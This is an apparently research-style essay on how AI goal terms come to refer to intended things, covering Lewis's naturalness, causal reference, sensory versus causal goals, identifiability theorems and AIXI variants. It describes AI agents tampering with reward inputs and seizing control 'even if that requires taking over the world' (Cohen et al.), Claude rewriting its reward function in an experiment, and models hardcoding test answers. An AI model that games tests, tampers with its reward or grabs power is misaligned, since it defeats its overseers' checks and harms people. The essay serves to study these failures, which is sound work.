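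Microphysics could also settle how objectively similar the members of everyday categories are and still be a poor guide to which categories support reasonable generalisations. Weatherson (2013), in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, notes that people easily generalise about colours, although things that share a colour may have little objective similarity. Being an electron is highly natural, but someone who didn't know this would have no good reason to generalise from one electron to the rest. He therefore distinguishes metaphysical naturalness, which concerns objective resemblance and laws, from epistemic naturalness, which concerns which generalisations are reasonable.

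### Williams's objection: words that refer to numbers

Williams agrees that Lewis's measure usually ranks the swapped interpretations below the ordinary one. An interpreter specifies them by modifying the ordinary interpretation, so if an ordinary definition takes $n$ symbols, the swapped definition will generally take at least $n+1$. But some swapped category might also have a short definition of its own that nobody has noticed.

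Williams's main objection uses interpretations built from scratch. Leon Henkin proved that every consistent theory in standard (first-order) logic is true on some interpretation, and the objects in that interpretation can be numbers. For example, the numbers 0 and 1 are enough for the theory "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog", with "dog" applying only to 0. Williams supposes that everything people take for granted is compatible with there being some finite number of things, $n$. An interpreter can then use the numbers below $n$ as the objects and specify each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to. The full list for all the predicates has some finite length $m$, which doesn't depend on what matter consists of.

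The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on how many layers of structure lie beneath the things we talk about. Williams imagines worlds that are exactly like ours from the quarks up, except that their quarks consist of smaller particles, which may consist of smaller ones still. The perfectly natural properties are always at the lowest layer, so every extra layer lengthens the definitions of "human" and "diamond". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list takes 10 million connectives, the ordinary interpretation takes 1 million, and each extra layer triples the latter. After three layers the ordinary interpretation takes 27 million, so the list is now the shorter of the two and is preferred. In such a "Pythagorean" world people would talk and behave exactly as we do, but their words would refer to numbers. Williams sees no reason to be confident that our own world isn't Pythagorean.

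This is a good objection to this measure, because it is hard to believe that discovering particles inside quarks could make diamonds less suitable as the referent of "diamond". Williams's remedy is to allow some large-scale properties to be natural in their own right, so that definitions can stop before they reach the most fundamental level. He considers this a serious drawback, because it adds to the basic structure of the world to solve a problem about meaning. He returned to the question in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams, 2011), which discusses three possible repairs, called macronaturalism, comparative naturalism and parochial eligibility.

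### From words to beliefs and desires

Another reply is that Williams refuted a theory Lewis never held. *Against magnetism* (Schwarz, 2014) argues that there is no evidence that Lewis ever endorsed a naturalness constraint on word meanings. An early draft of the case, *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz, 2006), describes the theory of language that Lewis defended elsewhere. By convention, people try to say "it's raining" only when it's raining, and such conventions determine when whole sentences are true. They don't determine what individual words refer to, but Schwarz says that this did not worry Lewis. Schwarz also gives a counterexample to global descriptivism. A community whose only sentences were "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining" could communicate well, although its total theory would be far too thin to fix any meanings.

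Not everyone accepts this reading. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, treats Lewis as a global descriptivist, though he finds this in tension with Lewis's view that thought does not get its content from language. In a 2019 blog post, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz replied to Frédérique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride, who read *Putnam's Paradox* as stating Lewis's own view. Schwarz conceded that a footnote in one of Lewis's later papers is the best evidence against his own reading. But Lewis wrote in 1984 that starting with attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, would be better, and he had already done so in the last pages of *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. The version that starts with attitudes bears more directly on goals, and it contains a swap that isn't harmless.

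In this version, an interpretation gives the subject a probability and a value for each possible world. It fits if it makes sense of what the subject would do after any evidence. Suppose a machine seals the stones it makes in a vault that nothing will ever open. In world A the stones are diamonds and in world B they are perfect imitations, but the machine's evidence and behaviour are the same in both.

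| Interpretation | Probability of A | Value of A | Probability of B | Value of B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants diamonds and thinks it is making them | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 9 |
| Wants imitations and thinks it is making them | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

The machine's behaviour cannot favour one row over the other, because its choices depend only on the two worlds' total probability and average value. Lewis concluded that any sensible interpretation has perverse counterparts that fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs depend on unknown errors in how a person pursues a reward, but Lewis's swap works even when the subject is perfectly rational, because odd beliefs compensate for odd desires.

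Lewis excluded the perverse interpretations with a principle of charity, which favours attitudes that would be reasonable for someone with the subject's history. Being reasonable partly consists in thinking and wanting in terms of natural properties. Weatherson holds that naturalness affects meaning in Lewis's theory only by affecting what is reasonable, which affects the content of thought and, through that, the meaning of language. On his reading, the theory relies on the epistemic kind of naturalness and avoids Williams's objection.

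Schwarz doubts that even this much naturalness is necessary. The principle of charity already rules out interpreting people as having a basic desire for a saucer of mud, though a saucer of mud is about as natural as a saucer of soup. Charity may be enough for interpreting people, but it is less reassuring for an artificial system, since what people normally want is poor evidence of what a very different system wants. Naturalness would also do little to separate the two rows of the table if the imitations are crystals of a single compound. The argument for the first row relies instead on reasonable belief, since the machine's evidence supports the belief that it is making diamonds.

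### Causal chains and property clusters

In the 1970s Kripke and Putnam proposed that reference depends on causal history. Kripke held that someone introduces a name for a thing, and later speakers pick it up from earlier ones. Putnam applied a similar idea to kinds. On his account, "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the liquid in our lakes and taps, which turned out to be H₂O. People in 1700 therefore referred to H₂O without having heard of hydrogen. On an imaginary planet where a different compound fills the lakes and looks and tastes the same, "water" would refer to that compound, even if people there had exactly the same thoughts and sensations as people here. *External Reference and Residual Magic* traces the proposal to Putnam's argument that nothing inside a thinker could pick out the intended objects without a "magical connection".

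The causal account is appealing for ontology identification because a term can keep its referent when theories change. Designers could show a machine some diamonds, define its goal term as "the same kind of thing as these", and leave the nature of that kind to be discovered later. But every sample belongs to many kinds. A stone in a ring is a diamond, a piece of carbon, a crystal and a gemstone, and a person who touches or sees it is in causal contact with an example of all four. Someone has to specify in what respect other things must be the same. Lewis thought that speakers do this with descriptions that mention causes, such as "the stuff that fills our lakes", and he added that a purely causal constraint would itself need natural properties to make reference determinate. So the causal account still needs a ranking of categories.

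W. V. Quine raised a finer-grained version of the difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and the linguist's observations fit all three, because a rabbit's parts and stages are present whenever the rabbit is. Lewis admitted that the alternatives seem only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all. The difference would matter to a goal that involves counting. A machine told to maximise the number of diamonds could reach an enormous total with a single stone if it counted undetached parts of diamonds. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this by specifying what to add up.

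The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of kinds suits strawberries better than a definition in terms of quarks does. On his view, many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Strawberries share an aroma, a texture and seeds on the outside because of their common ancestry and the way the plant develops. No single property is essential, so a white strawberry is still a strawberry. A plastic one is not, because the mechanism didn't produce its shape and colour. "Healthy" might also refer to a cluster, since the body regulates temperature, blood pressure and much else together.

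Boyd's clusters provide a large-scale naturalness that doesn't depend on how long a definition in terms of physics would be, which is roughly what Williams's remedy requires. But the clusters overlap, and some contain others. Garden strawberries form a cluster within the wider group of strawberry plants, which is itself within the rose family. A sample basket of garden strawberries belongs to all three, so designers still have to settle which one they mean.

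### Applying theories of reference to language models

The causal account has been taken up again in the debate about whether language models' words refer to anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning relates the form of language to something outside it, especially what speakers intend to communicate, and that training on text alone supplies only the form. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the text was written by people who were using words to refer to things. A person who has never met the mathematician Peano, and whose only belief about him is false, can still refer to him if they picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model's words may inherit reference in the same way.

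*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Kripke's account also requires whoever picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, and it is doubtful that a language model has such intentions. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that inheritance explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses, but finds the externalist account incomplete.

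Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument does little to show that an AI system's goals refer to the intended things. The Peano example shows that a speaker can inherit a word's reference while being wrong about everything that matters about the thing it refers to. A model's word "diamond" could likewise refer to diamonds even if the model would accept glass as a good example of one. The argument also concerns the words a model produces, whereas a goal depends on the internal states that guide the system's behavior.

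Lewis and the philosopher Donald Davidson each asked how an interpreter could work out what a person believes and means without knowing any of it in advance. Lewis's interpreter starts from all the physical facts about the person. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes an AI version in which the interpreter knows the algorithm, the system's computational states and the relevant facts about its environment, and has to work out the system's attitudes from these. This is a better starting point than behaviour alone, and researchers can inspect a network far more closely than a brain, but interpretation still needs constraints. In the vault example, an interpreter might find one internal variable for each kind of stone and still have to determine which variable stood for which. Facts about the environment could help, for instance if real diamonds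 had activated one of the variables during training.

### A fact about reference or a bias in the learner

In AI alignment, an appeal to naturalness can be a claim that naturalness helps determine what a system's states refer to, or a proposal that designers build in a naturalness prior, a weighting that makes the system favour natural categories when it learns. Lewis defended only the claim about reference. He thought natural properties feature in our thoughts because naturalness is part of what it is to be the content of a thought, not because "we're built to take a special interest" in them.

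Lewis's claim could be true without making any machine safer. Suppose designers train two machines on the same labels. One goes on making diamonds after 2030, while the other contains a mechanism that checks the date and switches to zirconia. That mechanism is the sort of positive evidence that can defeat the default, so Lewis's theory would interpret the second machine as aiming at diamond until 2030 and zirconia afterwards. This interpretation would be correct, but the machine would still make zirconia. Where a machine's workings give no such evidence, as in the vault example, naturalness can favour one interpretation over another, but both fit the same behaviour, so the choice between them doesn't change what the machine does. Even having the right goal doesn't ensure the right performance. In Lewis's example of addition, a student who intends to add might abandon the homework when the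 numbers get too big.

For "diamond" to refer to the intended category, the learning process itself has to favour natural categories. Telling the machine that "diamond" means the most natural category that fits the labels repeats the mistake Lewis found in Putnam, because it gives the machine another sentence to interpret, including the word "natural". Building the preference into the learning process requires a measure of naturalness that works on the machine's own representations. Lewis's measure would need a finished physics and a definition of "strawberry" that nobody can write.

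Quine's essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) is closer to what designers need. He argued that people can learn from examples because they are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection explains why this sense is fairly reliable. This sense is a bias within the learner, and it can guide learning whether or not Lewis is right about reference. A neural network lacks that evolutionary history and may group things differently than we do.

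If natural properties are the ones that matter to what causes what, a system that has to predict its surroundings may learn to represent them without anyone building in a preference for them. Whether this happens is an empirical question about learning, which can't be settled by a theory of reference. Even if it does happen, naturalness alone may not single out diamond as what a goal term refers to, because carbon and crystal are also fairly natural categories, and so perhaps is the pattern of light that a diamond sends into a camera.

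## The object or its image: learning a category from sensory data

A diamond and the light it sends into a camera almost always occur together in a system's experience, so the system could learn a goal about either one. Yudkowsky (2016) treated this as a separate open problem in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, using strawberries as the example.

A teacher puts objects in front of a webcam and labels each one "strawberry" or "not a strawberry". The system receives only the labels and a grid of pixel values. The teacher uses "strawberry" to mean the fruit that caused the pixels, but the system may learn that it means a certain arrangement of pixels. A *sensory goal concept* is a goal concept about patterns in the system's own input, such as those pixels. A *causal goal concept* is about things in the world that cause the input, such as the fruit. A system with the sensory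 concept could meet its goal by placing a picture in front of its webcam. Few human goals could be met that way. Someone who shows a system healthy patients to teach it the goal of curing cancer wants it to change the patients, not the video of them.

Yudkowsky also proposed a toy version of the problem, which he still considered difficult. It asks for an algorithm that meets five conditions:

- (a) It has a causal model of its environment.
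- (b) It can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of sense data.
- (c) It can learn a goal concept and pursue it.
- (d) It has the potential to fool its own senses or make fake versions of objects.
- (e) It demonstrably learns the causal goal, because it pursues only that version even when it could fool itself.

Condition (b) rules out a system that avoids sensory goals only because it can't form them. Condition (d) matters because a robot that can fetch fruit but can't reach its camera or make a picture will behave the same way whether its goal is the fruit or an image of it.

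### Which test cases separate the rivals

Four concepts could explain why the teacher says "strawberry" when a strawberry is on a pedestal in front of the camera. The table shows which of several cases fall under each concept. Here, an object "looks like a strawberry" if it would pass for one from every side, so a flat photograph does not count.

| Case | Strawberry-like pixels | Anything that looks like a strawberry | The fruit | Whatever the teacher calls a strawberry |
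|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fruit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Photograph in front of the lens | yes | no | no | no |
| Real fruit, with a cloth over the camera | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Plastic fruit, and the teacher knows it | yes | yes | no | no |
| Plastic fruit that fools the teacher | yes | yes | no | yes |

All the concepts agree on real fruit in plain view, so that example rules none of them out. The photograph and the cloth each eliminate the pixel concept, and the plastic fruit that the teacher recognises eliminates both the pixel concept and the lookalike concept. The last two columns, for the intended category and "whatever the teacher calls a strawberry", agree in every row except the bottom one. They would also agree in any number of extra rows with correct labels, because labelling correctly means saying "strawberry" exactly when the object is a strawberry. Only a mistaken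 label can distinguish the two concepts, and it counts as evidence against the intended category. At best, then, the labels leave the two concepts tied.

Even the useful rows help only if the system has evidence of the difference. A good plastic strawberry produces the same image as a real one, so a system with only the image would receive identical pictures with opposite labels. It would need another clue, such as a reading from a scale or footage of someone taking the object out of a toy box. But those clues are also input, so a sensory concept that covers the system's whole record, such as "the kind of input that strawberries usually produce", can fit them as well as the causal concept does. Once the system can forge the clues, however, it can satisfy the sensory concept without a strawberry being there.

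### Why labels favour the end of the chain

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* traces the causes of a label. A farm grows a strawberry, one person carries it to a pedestal, and a second person sees it, judges that it is a strawberry and presses a button. The designers want the label to refer to the strawberry, but they are using the second person's judgement and button press to indicate it.

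Concepts nearer the button in the causal chain fit the labels better. In Arbital's example, the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. No fact about strawberries predicts that label, but a concept about button presses can take banana peels on the floor into account. It also includes whatever about strawberries leads people to press the button, so it predicts the other labels just as well.

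Suppose, for illustration, that 3 labels in every 1,000 are mistakes. The hypothesis that the label means "the fruit", with mistakes treated as random noise, needs about 30 extra bits to encode 1,000 labels. A hypothesis that predicts every mistake avoids those extra bits but needs a model of the teacher. If that model takes 5,000 bits, a learner with a simplicity prior will still strongly favour "the fruit" after 1,000 labels. After a million labels, the noise has added about 29,500 bits, and the learner will favour the teacher model. The switch happens far sooner if the system's world model already includes the teacher, because the goal concept then only has to point to that part of it. If pointing to the teacher's judgement takes 20 bits more than pointing to the fruit, 1,000 labels are enough.

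A system could learn the right concept early and lose it later, once it understands people. Arbital lists several ways to prevent this. A conservative system would stick closely to the labelled examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberries from the same supermarket. A system could also ask people which concept they meant, but it would have to describe the alternatives instead of testing them. If it put a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal to test whether it counts, the person would press the button, and the result would favour the wrong concept.

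A more specialised method is to forbid the learned link between object and label from passing through the system's model of the person. Arbital warns that the system might then learn a property of the object so complicated that it amounts to a hidden model of the person's reactions. Capping the complexity of the strawberry concept might prevent this, as might a rule that gathers all inferences about the person in one place. Arbital does not regard the task as impossible, but both remedies require the designers to know which part of the world model represents the person, which is itself a case of the ontology identification problem.

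### Aiming at the cause of the pictures

Designers could instead define the goal term as "the cause of these pictures". AIXI's programs have no labelled parts, so the designers would have to restrict the hypotheses to causal models, which consist of variables and arrows showing which variables directly influence which others. A variable is a cause of the picture if setting it to a different value would change the picture. A program could search for variables that pass this test without advance information about how the model represents strawberries.

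Too many variables pass the test, including the farm, the fruit, the light it reflects, the lens and the electric charge on the camera's sensor. Choosing the nearest cause would select the charge. Choosing the third cause back would make the goal depend on how finely the model divides the causal chain, so the goal could change whenever the system added detail to its model of the camera.

Designers can rule out some candidates for what the category refers to by changing one link at a time. If strawberries from a garden are also labelled "yes", that is evidence against the farm as the referent. If changing the lamp or lens leaves the label unchanged, that is evidence against those links too. Designers can't rule out the teacher this way, because a teacher with no connection to the fruit can't supply correct labels.

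*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a related approach, which locates hidden structure in a model by searching for the "reason" for particular correlations in the model's output. The game of life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. ARC says everything in the example would apply equally to identifying "strawberry" within a model of quantum field theory. With several sensors, the idea gives a less arbitrary way to choose a link. If a camera, a scale and a chemical sensor respond together, the lens can't be the reason, because only the camera depends on it. The farm still could be, since without it there would be no fruit to detect.

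### Near and distant readings of reward

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) finds the same ambiguity in reinforcement learning. Michael Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, and software reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The reward could be the number on the box (the distant reading) or the number the camera records (the near reading). Both readings fit the agent's past equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

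The argument then needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen's example is an agent that moves through a series of unfamiliar video games and has to work out what scores points in each.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth the price. Cohen says this need not be true, and he has designed an agent for which it fails.
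3. It has no large built-in bias towards the distant reading. A chess program probably does, since "winning is rewarded" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that checks who has won. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers can represent the near reading at little extra cost.
4. Testing the two readings is cheap. The agent could put a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera and see which number it receives. For an agent that cares about only its next few rewards, even a short test may cost too much.
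5. An agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably find some way to take control of its reward for good, even if that requires taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win. The weaker players here are the people trying to stop it.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test and the result favours the near reading. If the last two also hold, the agent will probably then seize whatever it needs to protect the camera's input, even from remote dangers such as a comet. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as a competition for energy that leaves people with none for growing food.

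As with the plastic strawberry, the test can have only one result, because the agent learns that result through the camera. One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting the paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message would need a separate channel, perhaps a button. The near reading would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is slightly longer but still fits the training data. He thought it worth investigating whether many such complications could make the near reading too complex for the agent to consider.

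The argument depends on the assumption that the agent tries to maximise reward. Alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the kind of training he had in mind, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, making it more likely to repeat what led to the reward. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever computations recognise trash and pick it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

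Turner also argued that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that wants reward. If an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. This weakens the case for the near reading but doesn't support the intended one, since Turner's robot might equally have learned to make trash disappear from its camera's view.

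The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Turner limited his to "model-free" training, in which the algorithm doesn't plan with an explicit model of the world, while Cohen was describing agents that plan. Turner accepted that AIXI, which does plan, would maximise reward. The distinction isn't sharp, because model-free training can produce a network that has learned to plan. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen added that an agent which has to master new tasks as they arise must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and that the agent can interfere with those observations. In his terms, saying that a program "just wants to win at chess" means that it has a huge bias towards the distant reading, so assumption 3 already covers Turner's robot.

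In a later post, Turner conceded that he had overlooked the fact that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the outset. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. As evidence he cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This result covers only an older model and one kind of tampering, and Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to test reliably why a system acted as it did.

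He distinguishes reward-seeking from "specification gaming", which he says happens often in frontier models. For example, a model asked to write a function may instead hardcode the expected test answers. This is already an ontology identification failure, even though the system never touches the reward signal. The designers meant "a working program", but the system's behaviour fits "whatever passes the tests", a concept further down the chain.

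### What data can reveal about hidden causes

A causal goal concept requires a world model with a variable for the fruit. Whether a learner can recover such variables from pixels is partly a mathematical question. A hidden variable is *identifiable* if it is the same in all candidate models that perfectly fit the data, apart from harmless differences such as the order or scale of the variables.

Nonlinear independent component analysis starts from the assumption that a few independent hidden causes, combined by some unknown reversible function, produce the data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that this is far too weak to identify the causes. Take an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose brightness varies continuously, and define

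$$y_1=F(x_1),\qquad y_2=F(x_2\mid x_1).$$

Here $F(x_1)$ is the proportion of images whose first pixel is no brighter than $x_1$, and $F(x_2\mid x_1)$ is the proportion whose second pixel is no brighter than $x_2$, among images with that value of $x_1$. The variables $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent of each other, and together they determine both pixels. They therefore qualify as hidden causes, although $y_1$ is just the first pixel on a different scale. A learner that relied on independence alone could mistake part of the image for a cause of the image.

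Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables tracks one underlying factor. Suppose a strawberry's ripeness $r$ and the brightness of the lamp $l$ are independent and follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

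$$u=\frac{r+l}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{r-l}{\sqrt2}.$$

These mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any process that makes images from $r$ and $l$ has a counterpart that makes exactly the same images from $u$ and $v$, so no one can tell from unlabelled images which pair is real. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the tuning settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and nobody could reliably pick out the good models without labels. A network may still separate ripeness from lighting in practice, but its architecture or training must then have favoured that separation, since the images alone do not.

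Additional kinds of data can distinguish $r$ and $l$ from $u$ and $v$. Suppose a second set of photographs comes from a room where the lamp varies more, with the variance of $l$ equal to 4. Then $r$ and $l$ are still independent, but $u$ and $v$ are not, because their covariance is $(1-4)/2=-1.5$. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) proved a general theorem based on this idea in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. If there are $n$ factors, each with a distribution described by $k$ quantities, then $nk+1$ sufficiently different environments identify the factors up to simple transformations. The learner has to know which environment each image came from.

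Interventions help in a similar way. Turning up the lamp changes $l$ but not $r$, whereas it changes both $u$ and $v$. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires et al., 2023) shows that when hidden variables may cause one another and all relationships are linear, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify them all. If even one variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the same data. For nonlinear relationships, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen et al., 2023) proves that two different interventions on each variable are enough, as long as each intervention completely overrides the variable's usual causes.

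Sparsity can replace some of this control. Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, used sequences in which each action or earlier variable affects only a few hidden variables. If the pattern of connections is suitable, the description with the fewest connections recovers the hidden variables, though not their order or scale. Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, found that many of these methods rely on knowing what stays the same across groups of data, whether or not the groups come from interventions.

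These theorems assume unlimited data and ideal conditions, and the methods based on them have performed poorly outside those conditions. For *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built an optical experiment with known causes that satisfied the field's core assumptions. Every method they tested failed to recover the causes, and most also failed on a simplified simulation of the experiment.

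Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If the agent performs optimally, the model is exact. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to meet Yudkowsky's condition (a). But the theorem takes the variables as given, so it doesn't address how a learner comes to represent fruit from pixels.

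The identifiability results also do not establish which variable a goal refers to. At best they give the designers an unordered list of variables, and someone still has to identify which one represents the strawberry. When the data include the teacher's labels, the teacher's opinion is another hidden cause that a successful method would recover.

### When the most probable cause is a simulator

Christiano described a case in which the system reasons well but "the cause of these pictures" refers to something absurd. Suppose the system is advanced enough to consider what distant superintelligences might do, and one of them runs a million simulations of the system, each with exactly the input that the real system receives. If the system thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, the odds are a million to one that it is in a simulation. The most probable cause of its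 strawberry pictures is then a file on the superintelligence's computer, and the superintelligence decides what is in the file.

If a system uses Solomonoff's simplicity prior, the simulators needn't exist in our universe. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops this version of the argument and credits it to Christiano. As in Arbital's extreme case for AIXI, the hypothesis is a program that simulates a universe where intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might realise that reasoners elsewhere rely on the prior, and that certain short programs read their output from a particular place in their universe. They could then write a convincing stream of camera data there. They would predict accurately for years to keep their program's weight, then change the predictions when a mistake would benefit them. A single error at that moment may be enough, and Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't rule it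 out because it only limits the number of errors.

The simulators' civilisation adds nothing to the length of the program, because it arises from the laws of their universe. In an example with invented numbers, the ordinary hypothesis takes 300 bits for the laws of physics and 200 to locate the camera in the universe, for a total of 500. The laws of the simulators' universe take 320 bits. The simulators choose a place for their output that takes only 50 bits to describe, and they divide their efforts among $2^{80}$ cameras attached to influential machines, which adds the equivalent of another 80 bits. Their total is 450 bits, so the prior makes their hypothesis $2^{50}$ times as probable as the ordinary one.

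One reply is that the simulators could not understand the prior well enough to exploit it. The exact prior is uncomputable, and a computable approximation might have to include approximations of the simulators, who are themselves trying to approximate it. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses this doubt. The sceptic argues that the simulators could succeed only if controlling the prior took much less computing power than using it, and that nobody has shown this is possible. A respondent answers that such gaps are common, because almost every problem has algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency.

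The system could also adopt a policy of acting as if it were outside any simulation. Simulators would then gain nothing by running copies of it, since neither the copies nor the original would respond. But to follow the policy, the system has to recognise which of its hypotheses involve simulators. This is hard when the hypotheses are arbitrary programs, for the same reason that it is hard to find diamonds in them.

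Unlike AIXI, a trained neural network may never generate a hypothesis of this kind, which is a good reason not to treat the case as a forecast. But this does not justify the rule that a goal term refers to the most probable cause of the input, because the network's limited range of hypotheses, not the rule, excludes the simulators.

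## Finding a category inside a world model, and again after the model changes

Designers could try to keep simulators and other strange programs out of an agent's hypotheses by allowing only hypotheses stated in an ontology they understand. The goal term would then have a fixed place in every hypothesis. Arbital examines this idea with an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic, whose designers know about atoms but not what is inside them.

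### An agent that believes only in atoms

AIXI-atomic is a variant of AIXI-tl that considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each simulation represents an atom as a token containing its atomic number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon tokens whose lists contain exactly four other carbon tokens. A short program can compute this count for any universe AIXI-atomic considers, but nobody knows how to write one that measures diamond in the arbitrary programs AIXI considers.

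The example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the simulations match everything the programmers have observed. Classical physics gets some familiar phenomena wrong (it implies that a hot object radiates unlimited energy at short wavelengths), so the simulations include whatever ad hoc rules they need to correct it. The second is that the agent knows how each universe produces its sense data. Every simulated universe contains one special computer, the agent's own, and a simple function converts the simulated light that reaches its webcam into webcam data.

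AIXI-atomic weighs hypotheses and plans as AIXI does, but it maximises the expected amount of diamond instead of reward. None of its hypotheses describes a quantum world directly, but some contain computers made of classical atoms, which can simulate quantum physics. The restriction on its hypotheses was meant to exclude simulators, yet once AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis that still fits is that an enormous computer of this kind is running a simulation and controlling what the webcam receives.

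AIXI-atomic then tries to maximise diamond in the universe that contains the giant computer. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the system would do. A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on making diamonds. AIXI-atomic has no procedure for rebinding its goal in this way, and nothing prompts it to look for one, because its utility function still assigns a definite value to every universe it considers possible.

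Arbital adds that an agent which gives quantum universes zero probability behaves exactly like one which believes in them but values them all equally. To see why, split the expected utility of an action $a$ into two parts:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{h\ \text{atomic}}P(h)\,U(h,a)\;+\sum_{h\ \text{quantum}}P(h)\,U(h,a).$$

For AIXI-atomic, $P(h)$ is zero for every quantum hypothesis, so the second sum is zero. A second agent is almost certain the world is quantum, but its utility is a constant $c$ in every quantum universe. Its second sum is $c$ times the total probability of those universes, which is the same for every action and so can't affect the choice. If both agents give the atomic hypotheses the same relative weights, they rank all actions in the same order.

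Suppose that pressing carbon would make 1,000 kilograms of diamond if the world is quantum, but none outside the simulation if the world is simulated. Sending a message to whoever runs the simulation would make no diamond if the world is quantum, but an expected 10 grams outside the simulation if there is one. An agent that wants ordinary diamonds and is 99.9999% sure the world is quantum will press carbon. AIXI-atomic will send the message, and so will an agent that is equally sure the world is quantum but cares only about diamonds made of basic atoms. Only the possibility of a simulation affects what these two agents choose, however unlikely it is, so they might still gather a great deal of power and material to act on it.

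Arbital compares this to the distress some people feel when they learn that everything is made of atoms and wonder what that means for love or free will. Human desires evolved together with certain ways of representing the world, including other people, and they don't automatically attach to a description in terms of particles.

Designers today would write AIXI-atomic's hypotheses in terms of quantum fields, which would avoid this particular failure. The same kind of failure could still occur if something more fundamental than those fields exists, so Arbital recommends a design that doesn't assume anyone knows the final ontology, or at least a prominent warning that the design depends on that assumption.

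### Hypotheses that designers can read

AIXI's hypotheses are too varied for anyone to locate diamonds in them, and AIXI-atomic's are too narrow to describe the real world. Arbital proposes something in between, a "transparent prior" over hypotheses written in a language that designers can read. Every computable sequence of sense data would still have an explanation in that language, but not every program would count as an explanation.

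Arbital gives the dynamic Bayesian network as an example, though it calls the example unrealistic. This type of causal model has a separate set of variables for each moment and can describe a very wide range of environments. A richer language might describe objects, causal relations between them, and categories arranged by similarity. The hope is that the simplest accurate model in that language would already include diamond as a category, perhaps number 803,844, in a list that the designers know how to find.

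A readable language general enough to express an interpreter brings back AIXI-atomic's problem in a milder form. As Arbital notes, the only natural way for a network to represent the environment might be to simulate another program that does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a readable model of the environment takes 5,000 bits, while an unreadable program takes 3,000 and an interpreter for it, built from causal variables, takes 500. A simplicity prior then favours the interpreter and program together over the readable model by $2^{1500}$ to one. The designers can read every variable and arrow in the interpreter, but diamond is represented somewhere in the program it runs, which they can't read. A readable language therefore helps only if the real environment is simpler to describe in it directly than through an interpreter.

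### Ways of attaching the goal

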